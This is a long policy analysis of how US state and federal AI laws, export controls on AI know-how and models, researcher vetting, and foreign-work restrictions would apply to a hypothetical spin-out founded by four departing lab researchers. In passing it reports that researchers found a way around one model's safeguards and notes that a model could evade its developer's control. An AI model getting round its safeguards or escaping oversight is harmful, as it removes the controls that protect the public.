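New York's original law would have covered the founders sooner. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and "has spent over one hundred million dollars in compute costs" on training such models. The founders' $140 million run would have met this test before the company had earned anything. The company would have needed a written safety protocol and appropriate safeguards before releasing a model, and it could not have released one that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

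Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the amendments replaced this test with one based on revenue. The change postpones the main duties for the founders by at least ten months, but makes little difference to an established company, which would meet either test.

California's legislature also narrowed SB 53 through amendments. According to the State Assembly committee's analysis, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. That provision could have mattered to the founders, because the attorney general might have used it to cover well-funded companies with no revenue without waiting for a new statute.

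### Proposals in Congress

A federal law might use the same revenue test. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would require safety frameworks only from developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to ArcaMax. In July its sponsors introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that duties under the bill would vary with the developer's size.

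By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals before it: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. If Congress defined "advanced" by computing power or capability, the founders would need that approval in March 2028 unless it exempted companies with low revenue.

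*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), bases coverage on training compute and spending rather than revenue. It would cover a developer that has started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The founders' company would meet both conditions before the end of its first large training run. The blueprint also counts internal use as deployment, so the company could not avoid the duties by keeping the model in-house. ARI adds that the Trump administration already regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. The administration could therefore block a new company's first release even if the company met no published threshold.

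### What happened to real spin-outs

Since 2021 several groups of senior researchers have left leading laboratories to start their own companies.

| Company | Founded | Where the founders had worked | Early funding | First competitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | OpenAI | $704 million by April 2022 | Claude, March 2023, after about two years |
| Mistral AI | April 2023 | Google DeepMind and Meta | About €490 million by December 2023 | Mistral Large, February 2024, after ten months |
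| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Mainly OpenAI | $3 billion by April 2025 | None by the end of 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | Mainly OpenAI | $2 billion by July 2025 | None by the end of 2025 |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Google | $1.2 billion by December 2026 | Too new to judge |

Today's American thresholds would have excluded Anthropic for years. The company says its annualised revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, so it probably first earned more than $500 million in a calendar year in 2024 or 2025. It would therefore not have become a large frontier developer until four or five years after its founding. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations would not have applied much sooner. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its best model, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. By then the company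 had been among the leading AI developers for at least a year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year also would not have covered Anthropic when it built the first Claude, because the company raised only about $1 billion in total in its first two years. The EU's threshold would probably have covered Anthropic from early 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus. Outside estimates put that model's training compute slightly above 10^25 operations.

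Mistral, a French company, was much faster. When it released Mistral Large, it reported that only GPT-4 scored higher among the models available through an API. Mistral had little revenue, had raised far less than $1 billion, and had almost certainly not trained a model using anywhere near 10^26 operations. Only the EU's threshold could have covered it, and the EU's rules did not yet apply.

Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab are closer to the four founders' case, since both raised billions before they had much to sell. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two others and announced that it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. A revenue test may never apply to such a company, but a spending test could if the company spent its money quickly enough. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former chief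 technology officer Mira Murati, began by selling a tool that lets customers fine-tune other developers' open models. It could earn money from that tool without training a frontier model.

Future spin-outs may reach a compute threshold sooner than these companies did, because computing power is getting cheaper and leading models are using more of it. Crowell & Moring report that only a few models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. No similar trend will bring companies such as Safe Superintelligence over a revenue threshold.

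### Deals that bring researchers back

Some founders soon join or return to a large company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two of the founders of the start-up Inflection AI, along with most of its staff. It also reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Inflection had reported using about 10^25 operations to train one of these models. That August, Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The deal brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, who had left Google in 2021 to start the company. Amazon hired the leaders of the start-up Adept the same year.

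Individuals also move back to established developers. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in 2025. In January 2026, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab, which they had co-founded.

These moves narrow the gap, because researchers who join a large company come under its safety framework, and the start-up they leave may stop training large models, as Inflection did. But the regulator has no control over any of this. A large company buys a team when it wants the people, and Character.AI had operated for almost three years before Google did so. The deals also don't remove what a start-up has already released.

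The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined the Inflection deal as a possible merger, although Microsoft had not bought the company. In September 2024 it decided that it could review the deal, because a team with its know-how, together with a licence to the technology, could amount to a business. It then cleared the deal on competition grounds.

### Why the law would treat the company as new

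Even if a team and its know-how can amount to a business, the British decision doesn't go so far as to let a regulator treat the founders' company as a continuation of their old employer. Microsoft made an agreement with Inflection, paid it and received a licence, whereas the four founders have resigned and their old employer has transferred nothing to them.

The state laws would not help either. They add together the revenues of affiliates, meaning companies "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" one another, and the old employer does not control the new company. If the old employer bought a controlling stake, its revenue would count and the start-up would be a large frontier developer from its first training run. A minority investment would not normally have this effect. New York and Illinois also treat a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person, so the founders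 could not avoid the law by operating without a company. This provision would not link them to their old employer, though, because they are competing with it, not acting in concert with it.

Under New York's original law, a company that received the full intellectual property rights in a frontier model also took on the duties attached to it. The founders left the model behind, so they would have received neither the rights nor the duties.

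American labour law has gone further than most in holding new companies to the obligations of old ones. In *Fall River Dyeing v. NLRB* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a business started by a former officer of a failed textile company and one of its customers had to bargain with the old workers' union. But that business had bought the old company's plant and machines, carried on the same work, and hired mostly the old company's employees. The AI founders left a company that is still operating and still has all its chips and nearly all its staff. To treat their new company as its successor, a court would have to hold that what the founders remember is a company asset that carries duties with it, which would turn an entity-based rule into a rule about people.

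### How legislators could close the gap

Changing the threshold would be simpler. Legislators could make it count planned spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, but a regulator would find a plan harder to check than past spending, particularly at a private company whose budget changes every few months.

Money raised would be a better measure than revenue for new companies. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, beginning by January 1, 2027. One aim is for "large frontier developer" to apply to "well-resourced frontier developers". A new company with $2 billion in the bank and little revenue is well resourced, but the revenue test misses it. The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, and whether outsiders can verify it. Investment rounds meet both criteria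 fairly well, because companies usually announce them and American start-ups often have to report them to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

For example, California could treat a frontier developer as large if it had either earned or raised $500 million. The founders' company would then have its full duties from October 2027, fifteen months earlier than under the present law. A test based only on money raised would have covered Anthropic from April 2022, almost a year before it released Claude. That test would miss a company that needed less money, as Mistral did at first. It would also miss a laboratory that a rich parent company funded internally, but the parent's revenue would count under the revenue test because the two are affiliates.

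Requiring registration before training would alert regulators to a new company earlier without imposing the full set of duties on it. *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (California Legislature, 2024) shows that an April 2024 draft of SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, went much further. Before training a model, developers would have needed the ability to shut it down, unless they had first determined that it was safe. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was less demanding. It required companies to report planned and current training of models above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

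New York and Illinois already have most of what they would need for a register. Their ownership statements require little more than names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but only large developers have to file them. If the legislatures extended the requirement to every frontier developer and waived the fee for small ones, a new company would have to file a statement before its first large training run. Filing would not make the company safer, but it would let officials know which companies to watch. The form would take an afternoon to fill in.

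Registration depends on companies coming forward. Chip owners and cloud providers could help identify those that don't, since the founders cannot rent 32,000 chips without a supplier noticing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained certain large models. The proposal would not have covered the founders, because their company is American. A broader rule could require suppliers to report any customer that used enough chips for long enough to approach 10^26 operations.

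A supplier can count chip-hours more easily than it can tell what the chips are doing, so the regulator would still have to ask the customer whether it was training a new model or running an existing one for its users. Suppliers' reports would also reveal little about the first nine months, when the founders were using few chips to develop methods. If the founders moved abroad, the reporting duty would help only if the chips belonged to a company that the participating states could regulate.

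### The case for leaving small newcomers out

Legislators exempted small developers on purpose. In SB 53's findings, the legislature called for a law that tracks the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and accepted that smaller companies' models may need further legislation. Representative Scott Franklin similarly defended the FRONTIER Act by arguing that not every developer needs the same regulation.

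There are good reasons to exempt companies with little revenue, beyond saving regulators' time. Such companies usually have few customers, so a faulty model is likely to harm fewer people. New companies also compete with established ones, and some are founded by people who want to work more cautiously. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety. Heavy duties in 2021 might have delayed them while barely affecting OpenAI.

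OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, published in June 2026, also promises to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups. Khan (2026) objects in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the proposal, that this promise is "asserted rather than engineered" and that audits and evaluations before release would still act as a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier tier. How much this mattered would depend on where the threshold was set and who paid. A revenue threshold answers the objection fairly well, since a company starts paying only when it has substantial income from customers.

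These arguments are strong for a company with twenty staff and $30 million but weaker for one with $2 billion, which can afford to write a safety framework and hire an auditor. Revenue also measures how widely people use a model, but a model that evades its developer's control, or a thief who steals its weights, can do great harm before the company earns anything.

California could keep its exemption for small companies but base it on money raised as well as revenue. The founders would then have nine months to hire people and try out ideas without paperwork, and would take on the full duties when they began a training run that few companies could afford.

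## When does sharing AI know-how with a foreign colleague count as an export?

US export law has no revenue or compute threshold, so it applies to the four founders' company from its first day. It can apply to a conversation between two of the founders in their own office. The law treats sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export, and may require a licence. The government does not currently require a licence for most AI know-how, although it briefly required one for two AI models in June 2026.

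### Technology, release and nationality

The rule appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls on civilian goods with possible military uses. The rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, which computers run. It also covers "technology", which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as information, tangible or not, needed to develop, produce or use a product or software.

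A release happens in one of two ways. A foreign person may inspect something that reveals the technology, or people may exchange it with a foreign person orally or in writing. Explaining a secret method at a whiteboard is therefore a release. A glance may not be. When the Bureau revised these definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

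Whether a release needs a licence depends mainly on which country the export would go to and whether the technology is on the Commerce Control List. Technology that falls under the regulations but is not on the list can go to most countries, including China, without a licence, unless the government has restricted the recipient or the purpose.

The Bureau of Industry and Security treats the export as going to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. In an example from its *Deemed Exports FAQs*, an Indian citizen who later becomes British counts as British, even if they keep their Indian citizenship. Two engineers born in Shanghai could fall under different rules if one has since become Canadian. The Bureau exempts US citizens, US permanent residents, refugees and people with political asylum.

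### Published information and fundamental research

The regulations do not apply to information that anyone can obtain, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website. A researcher can also send an unpublished paper to a foreign co-author or a journal if they intend the information to become public. Harvard Law Review connects the exclusion of published material with the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. The exclusion is also practical, because requiring a licence to share a paper with one colleague would achieve little if everyone else could download it.

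A similar exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. They must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Much university work qualifies, but the secret methods of a frontier AI company do not. Under the Bureau's rules, results become subject to the regulations once a company decides to keep them proprietary.

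The founders may therefore share with anyone what they remember from published papers. Their old employer's unpublished methods are subject to the export regulations, but they would no longer be if a rival published the same methods.

### Which AI know-how does the government control?

The Commerce Control List has no entry for general methods of training AI models. The government came closest in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* created an entry for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

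The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, whereas Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. The difference matters because on August 17, 2026 the Bureau's published regulations still contained a provision extending US control to certain weights produced abroad with American-controlled chips. Even when the rule was new, it applied to weights and not to the methods used to train them, so it would not have restricted what the founders remember.

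Some AI work can still involve controlled technology. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that a model's output can be controlled technology, depending on what the model produces. If a company tests whether an unreleased model can help someone build a chemical weapon, and it can, the person running the test has received information that the government restricts.

### Applying for a licence

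Suppose the Chinese founder is due to help run such tests a year before resigning. Their employer first has to work out what the model might reveal and whether any of that is on the control list. If it is, the employer looks for an exception. Some exceptions let nationals of partner countries see certain technology without a licence, but Just Security notes that there is no comparable exception for Chinese nationals.

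The employer must then apply to the Bureau, which has published *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024). The application describes the technology and the work. According to Just Security, it covers a single person and includes their résumé, so that officials can judge the risk of the technology going elsewhere. While the application is pending, the employer must keep the researcher away from the controlled work. An approval may come with conditions on how the employer protects the technology.

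If the model might reveal technical data about weapons, separate, stricter arms export rules may apply. Under those rules, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. The employer often cannot know in advance which rules the model's answer will fall under. Just Security suggests keeping such employees off tests designed to draw out weapons information, while letting them keep general access to the model.

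Employers manage this through a technology control plan, a written procedure for deciding who may access controlled technology. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used such plans for decades. The Bureau looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. In this example, the plan might name an executive responsible for the tests, run them on a separate system, and train the testers not to discuss the answers in casual conversation.

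At companies outside AI, a log of who opened which files shows fairly well who has seen what. But an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in a file, so Just Security recommends that AI companies also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. Such a log would also help a company work out what a former employee had learned, though it would not include spoken conversations between colleagues.

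### The four founders before and after they leave

Only the Chinese national among the four founders counts as a foreign person, so the other three can receive controlled technology from a colleague in California without a deemed-export licence.

| Founder | At the old employer | At the new Californian company | At a company abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two US citizens | No deemed-export licence | No deemed-export licence | Remain US persons, but sharing listed technology with foreign colleagues is a release |
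| Indian national, US permanent resident | No deemed-export licence | No deemed-export licence | As the citizens, until they lose US permanent residence |
| Chinese national, work visa | Employer may need a licence for listed technology | New company may need its own licence | Colleagues may need a licence to share listed technology with them |

When the four resign and start their company in California, their export-control categories stay the same. The new company cannot rely on a licence that the government gave to their old employer. If the two Americans want to show the Chinese founder controlled technology that only they know, the company needs a licence first, even if it has only four people and no office. The Chinese founder can tell the others anything without a deemed-export licence, because an exchange between people in the United States is an export only if the recipient is a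 foreign person.

If the Chinese founder learned controlled technology at the old company, US law already treated that as an export to China. The licence, if there was one, was the government's chance to object. If the founder later moves to China and passes the technology to a new company there, US law may require another licence for the change of user. But by then both are outside the United States, and American officials would have trouble finding out what they had discussed.

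In the variant where all four move abroad, US-origin technology remains under US export law, and explaining it to foreign colleagues there is still a release. The Indian founder could also lose US permanent residence by settling abroad. The founder would then be a foreign person, and the two Americans could no longer freely explain controlled technology to that founder.

New technology that the company develops abroad is harder to classify. Under the Bureau's rules, foreign technology that draws on controlled US technology generally stays outside US control if the US technology accounts for no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few embargoed countries. The company must file a report before it relies on this exemption. It is unclear how to value a single remembered sentence about how to divide computing power between model size and data.

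### Using remembered know-how abroad

Before 2016, the regulations also treated a third kind of activity as a release, which was applying abroad personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States. Under that wording, a founder who used controlled know-how to solve a problem in a foreign laboratory could have released technology without sharing it with anyone. The June 2016 revision dropped this category, and the Bureau's current definition mentions only inspection and exchange.

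The change matters less than it might seem, because a founder who hires local engineers will have to explain things to them, and each explanation is an exchange. The regulations also still count "taking" an item out of the United States as an export. Since technology can be intangible, a prosecutor might argue that someone who memorised a controlled design takes it out of the country when they leave, though it would be hard to prove what they remembered at the time.

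The dispute is mostly theoretical for AI researchers at present, because it matters only if the technology needs a licence. Under the old wording, applying unlisted training methods in most countries would not have required one. A separate provision restricts some of what US persons do abroad to support weapons programmes and foreign military intelligence.

### The controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026

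On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department on June 12. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the letter as requiring an "individually-validated license" before any export of the two models, including a deemed export. The requirement applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed the same day that the order covered its own foreign employees.

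Anthropic cut off both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of why this happened. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in his letter the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later claimed that Anthropic had refused to withdraw a model after the government found that the model's safeguards had failed,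 and that the controls followed within two hours, according to Stan's *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026).

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its main terms, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained for another four days, during which Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

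Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. His announcement, reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, expressly included deemed exports. Anthropic restored access to both on July 1.

### Did the government have the power to do this?

Commerce sent an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it now needs a licence. Just Security noted at the time that the department had sent such letters fairly often to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Applying one to an AI model was new. Commerce based the letter on a regulation about military intelligence in specified countries and on a statutory power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the statutory power before.

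Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. Harvard Law Review adds that someone who sends a question to Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. The government might answer that a rival can train its own model on enough of Fable's replies. But source code can also be reconstructed from object code, with effort, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code.

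A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Rep. Liccardo's office asked in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had consulted other agencies and the public as the statute requires. Bureau head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

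These arguments help customers more than they help researchers inside the company, because many of those researchers work directly with weights and code. Harvard Law Review accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology, so a future order limited to foreign staff who handle weights would be easier to defend in court than the June 12 order.

Such an order would do little about know-how. The June letter restricted the two models but not the methods used to make them, and Anthropic's foreign researchers still knew how they had trained Fable 5 after they lost access to it. An is-informed letter also binds only the company that receives it, so if the four founders had worked for Anthropic and resigned on June 11, the letter would not have applied to their new company.

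However, Commerce could also send the new company a letter before it earns $500 million or starts a large training run. That makes export control the fastest way to regulate a spin-out, if officials know the company exists and what technology it has. Michael said in October that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and he mentioned past limits on foreign nationals' use of a technology. But officials able to act within two hours could act on weak evidence, and a company with four employees is less able than Anthropic to negotiate relief from the restrictions.

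### Vetting foreign staff or excluding them

The June letter revived a fear that the government would keep foreign researchers away from frontier AI altogether. Just Security cites a report by The Information that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American laboratories from accessing frontier models. Industry objections reportedly kept the idea out of the president's June executive order on AI.

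The article, published in July 2026, proposes vetting people according to how much harm their access could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
- Those who use unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, would face questions about their contacts with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties.
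- The few who could copy raw weights or switch off safeguards would undergo something closer to a security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks.

The middle level is modeled on an existing arms export rule, under which nationality alone does not bar a person from access. The proposal would spare most researchers serious intrusion. It would also be less crude than a ban, since a passport is weak evidence of whether someone will pass on secrets.

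California law requires an employer that commissions certain background reports from an outside firm to tell the employee what the inquiry covers and let them request a copy. An expert on economic espionage told the Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they do not want the person being checked to see the result. An article in Just Security proposes that the government do the sensitive part of the vetting and give the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 already offers AI companies help with vetting. Under the article's proposal, a researcher could lose access to their work because of a secret assessment that they cannot correct, a drawback the article does not discuss at length.

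The main objection to exclusion is that it would send able researchers to rivals. Many leading researchers in the United States come from abroad, and China recruits actively. Just Security does not measure how many would leave, but it is easy to believe that some would. A researcher whom the law bars from the most interesting work has a good reason to resign, and would take everything they had learned before the ban, including the know-how the rule was meant to protect.

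The FBI's arrest of an OpenAI employee in October 2026 gave supporters of tighter screening a new argument. The suspect is a Saudi national who joined the company in 2025, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had obtained permanent residence before he joined. Prosecutors have not charged him with foreign espionage, and the government has not said whether he acted alone, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

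Whether or not the accusation is true, the deemed-export rule would not have applied to him, because permanent residents are not foreign persons. Vetting only foreign persons would have missed him too. Companies that want to protect weights and secret methods from insiders need to vet everyone with sensitive access, including US citizens.

Dwoskin and colleagues also report that a senior member of OpenAI's national security team called in April for a faster route to citizenship for foreign AI workers. This might persuade more of them to stay, and once they became citizens, colleagues could share any controlled technology with them without a deemed-export licence.

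### What if the government listed training methods?

Commerce could add AI know-how to the control list. Mayer Brown suggests that it might use a temporary category to publish the technical features of models it is worried about, so that all developers would know whether the controls applied to them. A similar entry could cover unpublished methods for training models above a certain size.

A control-list entry for AI know-how would be difficult to draft. A broad entry would cover ordinary engineering, while a narrow one would go out of date as methods changed. The entry would also stop applying to a method as soon as anyone published it. And the regulations control information, whereas much of an experienced researcher's value lies in judgement. Judgement is hard to describe in a control list, and harder to pass on in the kind of conversation that a licence requirement could prevent.

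Under export law, even a well-drafted entry would leave three of the four founders free to use their old employer's methods at a new American company. It would mostly affect the fourth, who is Chinese. A large company can put one researcher on other work while it waits for a licence, but a company of four cannot easily keep its methods from one of its founders. The other three might start the company without their colleague, who would then have to find another American employer willing to apply for a licence, or leave the country.

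## Can a state control what its nationals do for foreign developers?

If the four founders set up their company abroad, the United States may still have some authority over the founders themselves. A state can make it a crime for its nationals, or for people who once held certain jobs, to do particular work anywhere in the world. The United States does this for nuclear technology, intelligence work and advanced chips, and Australia does it for military skills. Neither country has a similar rule for AI research in general.

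These laws depend on who does the work rather than what technology someone shares, so unlike deemed-export rules, they can apply even when no American technology is involved.

### The chip rule of October 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that US persons would need a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips in China. The rule covered processors of about 16 nanometres or below and denser memory chips. Earlier limits on US persons' activities concerned weapons of mass destruction, according to K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022). "US person" has a wider meaning here than in the deemed-export rules, because it includes anyone physically in the United States. The Chinese founder is therefore a US person under this rule while in California, and stops being one on leaving the country.

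Chinese chip companies relied on many managers who had trained in America. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 US citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed companies. Mezha.Media reported that at AMEC, which makes chipmaking equipment, the founder Gerald Yin and six other leading managers and researchers were American citizens. According to Pandaily's *Chinese-American Executives of Chinese Semiconductor Makers Face Challenges Amid Restrictions from U.S*, another equipment maker, Piotech, had at least four American executives. Cao reports in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* that several executives had become citizens while working in the American industry and then returned to China. In *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, Gordon (2022) thought that the rule could affect hundreds of Chinese-American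 executives and that some might have to choose between their citizenship and their job.

Some people left within days. YMTC, a leading maker of memory chips, asked employees who were US citizens or permanent residents to leave, according to TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working for Chinese semiconductor*. In Semiconductor Digest, IDTechEx analysts described a wave of resignations at YMTC, its competitor CXMT and two other Chinese chip organisations. Neither account gives the number of departures.

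The Bureau then narrowed the rule, first in guidance and a year later in the regulation itself. The current text is *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Its chip restrictions apply to US persons who authorise the delivery of goods, software or technology to an affected factory, carry out the delivery, or service the equipment. They do not apply to clerical work. They also exempt people who work for companies based in the United States or certain partner countries, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of the employer. The Bureau will usually refuse a licence to anyone the restrictions still cover.

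Under this narrower wording, an American does not automatically need a licence to manage a Chinese chip company or do research there. Handing over an unpublished manufacturing method might still count as delivering technology, but hiring engineers or deciding which experiment to run next probably would not. The rule is therefore a weaker precedent for controlling AI know-how than the 2022 resignations suggest.

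The same regulation restricts work for weapons programmes and military intelligence much more broadly. It forbids unlicensed "employment you know may assist or benefit" a chemical or biological weapons programme anywhere in the world. A similar ban covers work for military intelligence services in China, Russia and several other countries. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that these bans could cover helping to train AI models for such users.

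### Nuclear expertise

The American rules on foreign nuclear work, Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cover expertise directly. Anyone subject to US jurisdiction needs authorisation to take part, even indirectly, in producing plutonium or enriched uranium abroad. The rules define assistance to include "instruction, skills, training, working knowledge, consulting services", so an engineer who takes no documents can still break them. It makes no difference where or when the engineer learned the skill. Like the general export regulations, Part 810 does not cover published information or fundamental research.

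Most reactor work in approved countries needs only a report to the government. There were 51 approved destinations by June 2026, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026). Work anywhere else requires specific permission, and so does helping any country with the most sensitive technologies, such as uranium enrichment. Before giving permission, officials consider how much the help would add to what the country can already do and whether the country could get the same help elsewhere.

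A wilful violation carries up to ten years in prison, or life if the offender meant to injure the United States or aid a foreign nation, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations* (2024). The U.S. Department of Energy can also impose civil fines, which it capped at $112,131 per violation in 2022 and adjusts each year for inflation.

Prosecutions are uncommon. CNN (2017) described the case of Allen Ho, a nuclear engineer and naturalised American, as rare. Ho recruited American experts to help a Chinese state-owned nuclear company design reactor components, and arranged their travel and pay. He received two years in prison and a $20,000 fine. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*, the scheme ran from 1997 until April 2016, the month of his indictment. It lasted that long even though the experts were living in the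 United States.

### Former intelligence staff

Congress restricted the later careers of intelligence staff after Project Raven, a hacking operation in the United Arab Emirates. In 2009 the Emirates hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, which staffed the project with more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives. The operation first targeted Islamic State and later also reporters and human rights activists, according to *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021). In late 2015 the project moved to DarkMatter, an Emirati company. Three Americans who stayed on helped DarkMatter buy and use tools that break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything. CyberPoint had a US licence and had told the three that they needed a new one, but they never got it.

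Prosecutors charged the three under arms export and hacking laws. In September 2021, prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to certain terms. The terms included a payment of nearly $1.7 million, limits on their future jobs and a lifetime ban on US security clearances, according to Axios' *3 ex-U.S. intelligence officials confess to hacking for UAE* (2021). Van Grack and Folio, both former Justice Department lawyers, say the deal was lenient partly because it was hard to prove that the men knew they were breaking the law, since many of their colleagues had done similar work under CyberPoint.

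The new restrictions, passed in 2022, are in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. They apply to employees and contractors whose agency judges that they have access to exceptionally sensitive matters. For 30 months after leaving such a post, they may not do security-related work for a foreign government or a company that a foreign government directs or largely finances. For China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria, the ban is permanent. The agency can waive either ban for up to five years at a time.

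Former staff must also report any job of this kind when they accept it and every year afterwards, indefinitely. Wilfully breaking the ban or failing to report carries up to five years in prison. Agencies must warn people in writing when they take up a covered post and tell them how to opt out of one.

### Australia's permits for defence staff

Australia's *Defence Amendment (Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets) Act 2024* requires former defence staff to get a permit before working for a foreign military or government body, including some state-controlled companies. Other Australian citizens and permanent residents need a permit only to provide training in military tactics or in listed military technology. The law exempts work for New Zealand, Britain, the United States and Canada, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Safeguarding Australia’s Military Secrets* (2026).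 The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison.

How long a former employee needs permits depends on the job they held. The Australian Department of Defence says each period should last until the person's knowledge has lost enough value to be a low security risk. Defence Connect's *Safeguarding Australia’s military secrets* says the law can affect people who left within the past ten years. A permit lasts up to three years, and applicants can appeal some decisions.

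Police brought the first charge in April 2026, accusing a 25-year-old army reservist of serving in Ukraine's forces without permission, according to the Australian Federal Police's *SA Army reservist charged with breaching Defence legislation* (2026). He allegedly served for about eight months, ending in January 2026, according to Murray's *Reservist charged with fighting in Ukraine granted bail*. Even a conviction would be weak evidence of whether the law stops experts from helping Australia's rivals.

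| Rule | Who it covers | How long | Longest prison term | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rule | US persons, including anyone in the United States | While they remain US persons | 20 years | Resignations in 2022; no publicly known prosecution |
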